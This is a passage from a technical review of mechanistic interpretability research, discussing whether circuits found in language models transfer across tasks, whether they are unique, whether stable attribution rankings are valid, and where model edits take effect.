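A more direct test is to keep a selected set fixed and see whether it still works on altered inputs. Yao and colleagues did this with their agreement circuit in Pythia-1b. They replaced its components' activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, and measured how far the logit difference between the two verb forms shifted towards that sentence's value. On the original pattern, it went from +3.48 to −2.30, which is 83% of the way to the other sentence's −3.48. Adding an adjective made almost no difference. Adding an adverb just before the verb reduced the shift to 42%, and the logit difference still favoured the original verb form. The circuit therefore misses something that the model uses when there is an adverb in that position.

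Changing only the content words is an easier test. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) put new places and objects in the Mary-and-John sentences, and the effects of the main heads stayed essentially the same. *RESCUE* (2026) reworded whole problems. It located circuits behind recurring reasoning errors and ablated the same circuits on the reworded versions without searching again. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and error type, but the gains ranged from 8 to 66 percentage points, so an effect that survives rewording may still vary greatly in size.

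*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* again has the broadest test. It compares 136 pairs of variants of the same task, differing in grammar, complexity or subject matter, in three models. A circuit transfers if it is as faithful on the other variant as that variant's own circuit, within sampling error.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
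|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Contents of boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Under this criterion, even a modest loss of faithfulness counts as a failure if it exceeds the sampling error. Some losses were large, however. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three. Such one-way transfer may mean that the harder variant uses all the components the easier one does, plus others.

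### Rankings that transfer between related tasks

Some rankings remain useful when the task changes. In their work on Matryoshka attribution, Arora and colleagues learned a ranking of the heads and MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B for each of several tasks, then tested each ranking on the other tasks. Rankings transferred well between subtraction, addition and month arithmetic. Head 13 of layer 15 and head 21 of layer 16 ranked near the top for all three. Across pairs of tasks, transfer was better when the two sets of scores correlated more closely. This is almost bound to happen, since similar scores produce similar rankings, but the correlation gives researchers a quick way to predict which rankings will transfer.

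Overlap between two tasks' top components is not enough to show that the tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani cite earlier work that inferred a shared algorithm in GPT-2 Medium because the circuits for the Mary-and-John task and a task about coloured objects had 78% of their attention heads in common. In Li and Subramani's own results, however, addition and science questions also share many components. To support the inference, researchers need to show that the two tasks overlap more than unrelated tasks do, and that ablating the shared components damages unrelated tasks less.

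The neuron sets come closer to meeting the first condition. The sets for most pairs of tasks had a Jaccard index of at most 0.19, but those for the easy and hard science questions had one of 0.35 to 0.56. The two science tasks share a multiple-choice format as well as a subject. Format alone probably doesn't explain the overlap, because the colour questions have the same format and their neuron sets overlap much less with the science sets. The heads shared by the arithmetic tasks may take part in the calculation, or they may only carry the numbers to the position where the model calculates. Testing them on prompts that contain the same numbers but require no arithmetic would help to distinguish these possibilities.

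## Whether other components would have done as well

A selected set can pass every test described so far even if other sets would also have passed. The implication depends on the test. In the earlier model that computes *a* × *b*, the output needs both components, so two sets that share no components both pass a removal test without being competing explanations. In the max(*a*, *b*) model, either component is enough, so a researcher who finds only *a* and calls it the mechanism has missed an equally good alternative. Researchers call both situations non-uniqueness.

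### Twelve neurons and The Lion King

A demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire prompted a detailed study of this question. In the demonstration, as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes it, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", and removing a group of 18 neurons made it answer "Simba". Removing the group lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. The control is sound, but the experiment doesn't show whether removing ten of the neurons, or four different ones, would have had the same effect.

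Yavuz could not fit the 32B model in memory, so ran a similar experiment on three small models. Each of its 20 questions combines two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to identify Simba (the *bridge*) and then identify Scar as the killer of Simba's father. Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered correctly if it also knew both facts separately and the answer's logit was at least 1 above the bridge's. For each question, Yavuz selected twelve MLP neurons and patched each of their 4,096 subsets with values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". The answer *flips* if the bridge's logit overtakes the answer's.

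| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping subset, median (range) | 4 (1 to 6) | 2 (1 to 8) | 2 (1 to 7) |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Typical fall in the margin, own question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
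| Typical fall in the margin, other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

The full group is rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. These minimum sizes may be slightly too low, because each is the best of thousands of measurements with numerical errors of up to half a logit. Most flips also showed up in the models' written answers, which began with the bridge for 26 of the 32 questions. Such answers aren't always wrong. For example, the patched Qwen model wrote "Liverpool, England" when asked for the country where the Beatles were formed.

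The effects of the twelve neurons were nearly additive. The sum of their individual effects, scaled by about 0.8, explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. This makes the disjoint subsets less surprising. Suppose each of twelve neurons moves the margin by 0.6. If the margin is 3, any six neurons flip the answer, so two disjoint groups of six can each do it. If the neurons have the same effects but the margin is 5, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six.

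The same arithmetic may explain why disjoint subsets were more common when a model was less confident. Yavuz found them for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only four of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this exploratory, having chosen the cut-off after seeing the Qwen results, but additivity also predicts a cut-off near 4. Patching all twelve neurons typically raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7. The total shift was nearly 8, so two halves could each produce a shift of about 4. Disjoint subsets therefore probably reflect how close the model was to changing its answer, and are weak evidence for spare copies of a mechanism.

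Unlike the twelve neurons with a nearly constant signal in Yavuz's first study, these groups were specific to their question. They kept their effect when the question was reworded and had little effect on other questions. But they weren't specific to the bridge, because patching in their values from an unrelated two-fact question still lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, about half of the full effect. So part of the shift from "Scar" to "Simba" comes from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the wrong one.

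These results apply only to the twelve neurons selected for each question. Even where those twelve contain no disjoint subsets, an alternative may exist elsewhere in the model. The experiment also can't show whether Goodfire's 18 neurons were all needed.

### Stable rankings and valid ones

Researchers could hope to settle on one ranking by choosing the method whose results change least from one dataset to another. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues tested whether such stability is a sign of quality. They compared seven rankings in five models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. The items they ranked were rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one number in an attention or MLP layer. They zeroed the 30% of rows that each method rated least important, which should do little damage if the ranking is right. For stability, they compared rankings computed from 8 and 128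 texts. The results for Llama 3.1 8B include a ranking that combines integrated gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the technique behind RelP:

| Ranking | Rank correlation, 8 against 128 texts | Perplexity without the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size × typical input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66 |
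| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst. Both left Llama 3 with a perplexity above 128,000, which is roughly what it would get by guessing uniformly over its vocabulary. The attribution methods did far better than the activation and weight rankings in all five models at moderate levels of removal, though a perplexity of 66 still means serious damage.

A stable ranking has little random error, but it may measure the wrong quantity. The average size of an activation hardly depends on which texts are used, but with any texts it fails to reflect what later layers do with that activation. A ranking by weight size alone uses no data, so it would be perfectly stable even if it were worthless. Attribution scores also depend on gradients, which make the scores noisier because they vary more between texts, but also allow them to track a row's effect on the output.

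Eswar and colleagues conclude that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. They have good evidence that it isn't sufficient, but their claim that it isn't necessary goes too far, because even their least stable ranking had a correlation of 0.913. When the correlation is close to zero, as it was for Mishra's single neurons, the order is mostly error and can't be valid.

In a second, harder test, they scored rows by how much they favoured complying with harmful requests, compared with matched harmless ones, and zeroed the highest-scoring rows to make the model refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the attribution methods raised refusal of requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. Ranking by mean activation instead lowered refusal of hate requests from 49% to 12%.

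The control was well chosen. For LRP, they zeroed random rows instead, with the same number in each layer:

| Type of request | Refusal with LRP's rows zeroed | With random rows zeroed (mean of three sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

The effect therefore depends on which rows the method picks within a layer. The edits also raised refusal on a harder set of harmless requests from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 22 to 34 points even with the hate and crime edits. The medical and legal edits, which removed up to a tenth of all rows, left the model unable to do that mathematics at all.

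Edits based on integrated gradients and on LRP both produced refusal, but the two methods' top 1% of rows had a Jaccard index of only 3% to 6%, so they shared about 6 to 11 rows in every hundred. Eswar and colleagues infer that refusal is redundant and that each edit is one of many that would work. They explicitly don't claim that their rows are necessary or unique.

The second part of the inference is right, but the first doesn't follow from a removal test. If the model had spare copies of whatever makes it comply, it would still have complied after one copy was removed. If removing either of two disjoint sets stops the model from complying, the sets look more like factors in a product, *a* × *b*. In Llama 3.1 8B, LRP favoured late layers and integrated gradients favoured early ones, which would be expected if compliance passes through several stages and cutting any one of them is enough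 to stop it. This explanation fits Qwen3-8B less well, because both methods favoured early layers there but still selected different rows.

### Circuits that share almost nothing

A different set of components is a real alternative only if it can still do the task when the rest are removed. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for such alternatives in GPT-2 small by learning a mask over its edges for the Mary-and-John task. They then learned a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the total. With all other edges set to zero, both scored the right name above the wrong one on every sentence. They shared only 96 edges, about twice as many as random circuits of those sizes would. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks were nearly as different, and all had accuracies above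 90%.

Chen and colleagues distinguish this from backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. They claim that several mechanisms for the task are active at the same time in the intact model. One of their own results makes this doubtful. With the first circuit removed, the model keeps 93% of the second circuit's edges but picks the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. So the second circuit can't perform the task without the first unless most of the rest of the model is zeroed too. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial to both circuits, or zeroing thousands of other edges creates a solution that the intact model doesn't use.

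They also ran the search 20 times from different random starting points, without the penalty. They conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core, because only 20 of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. But requiring an edge to appear in all 20 circuits is very strict, since an edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each would appear in all of them only 12% of the time. Twenty random circuits of the same average size would have used about 15,000 different edges, with none common to all 20, so the real circuits overlap far more than expected by chance.

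With the penalty, all the circuits shared 11 edges, and a circuit of only those edges chose the right name more than 90% of the time. A circuit of just three of them was right 87% of the time. These three form a chain from the input through the first MLP block to head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) and on to the output.

This circuit is strange because Wang and colleagues had found that head 10.7 *lowers* the right name's logit. Without the inputs that normally direct its attention, the head probably attends equally to every word and lowers each name's logit once for each time the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would end up with the higher logit. If this explanation is right, the smallest circuit gets the right answer by a very different method from the full model's.

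When Chen and colleagues removed these three edges from circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52%. New searches that excluded the edges found no circuit more than 80% accurate. The searches succeeded again when each was limited to one order of names, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that no component is indispensable. But fixing the order makes the task easier. If every sentence follows the order "Mary and John … John", the answer is always the first name, so a circuit can get every sentence right without detecting which name is repeated.

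### Counting the explanations of a small network

Researchers can find alternative circuits in a large model, but they can't count them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues used networks small enough to test every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

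They also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways. For two candidate algorithms, they searched for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, at least one for each algorithm.

As each hidden layer grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

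These counts exaggerate the variety, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. But that can't explain how two different algorithms both match the same network perfectly. The result proves by example that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation. It doesn't show how often language models have serious alternative explanations, since these networks are tiny and only had to handle a few simple inputs.

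One of the replies Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it allows people to predict or control the model. This is a good defence of Eswar and colleagues' edits, where any set of rows that produces refusal with acceptable side effects will do. It is less helpful for understanding how the unedited model decides whether to refuse.

Another reply is to make the criteria stricter. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they see no good reason to reject a quite different explanation because it has one extra node. The smallest circuit may also be the least like the model, as the three-edge circuit in GPT-2 small suggests. Méloux and colleagues prefer criteria that also require a justification for what an explanation leaves out. In the max(*a*, *b*) model, only *a* and *b* together would meet such a criterion.

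Chen and colleagues' data suggest that stricter criteria leave fewer circuits to choose from. Using a different mask method, they trained some circuits only to choose the right name and others to reproduce all of the model's probabilities. In the Mary-and-John task, the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 under the first objective and 0.34 under the second. They attribute the increase to edges that preserve the model's general output and have little to do with the task, but a circuit that matches more of the model's behavior is still harder to replace with an unrelated one.

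Perhaps no criterion will ever select a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare this possibility to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that start from different quantities and make identical predictions.

### Where an edit works

The same problem arises in model editing. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that knowing where patching located a fact in GPT-J was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Part of the reason is that their main editing method had an average success above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for the fact's location to explain.

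That explanation is incomplete, because Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these variants, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and adding the patching result never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override what the others contribute. On this view, patching shows where the model carries the information, but that doesn't determine where to intervene.

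In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose activations best separated true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This is weaker evidence that the selected heads are special than it appears, because the probes and the vectors came from the same activations. The comparison therefore favoured the selected heads, much as Antverg and Belinkov's translation test favoured their own ranking.

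Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the random sets often did as well as the selected one, and both came close to fine-tuning the attention layers throughout the model. Of 24 heads chosen at random and edited alone, five worked as well as the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. If that sample is representative, about 200 heads in the model would each work as well on their own.

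A trained edit can add a behaviour at a place that previously had nothing to do with it, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour was there before. The selected heads may therefore still play a special part in the unedited model, even though editing random heads also succeeded. The selected heads did keep a small advantage over random ones when Wang and Veitch measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of judging what the model wrote.

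There is also evidence that location can matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the same number of parameters in different places. Some places were chosen by methods that measure a component's effect on the output, such as attribution patching, and others were the MLP layers that look up the fact. For the athletes, they identified these layers as the ones where a probe's accuracy at reading the sport from the model's activations rose quickly.

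Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the question was multiple-choice. After these edits, when Guo and colleagues retrained the model on half of the original facts, the model was also less likely to recover the other half. Edits guided by effects on the output were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Guo and colleagues suspect that output-based methods tend to select the components that extract a fact and put it into words. Changing those components can alter the answer to one kind of question while leaving the fact available for other kinds.

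This is compatible with the negative results, because those tested places chosen by patching or probes, while Guo and colleagues also used an account of the stages by which a model recalls a fact. Other work suggests that location plays a limited role. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that choosing individual neurons gave more successful edits than earlier methods based on patching and did less damage to similar but unrelated facts, with some loss of fluency. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo found that patching identified the best token to edit, the last one in the subject's name, and roughly the right range of layers, but they chose the exact layers by trying them. Even in the right place, edits often failed when the new answer was several tokens long, because the model fills in such an answer in steps and the edit had prepared it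 only for the first.

None of these experiments can check a location directly, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that judging one attribution method by another measures only whether they agree. Its alternative is to choose which parameters will store certain facts before training the model on those facts, so that researchers can compare a method's answer with the true location. Failing this test reveals a clear problem with a method, but a method that passes may still do worse on an ordinary model, where training could have spread a fact over many places.
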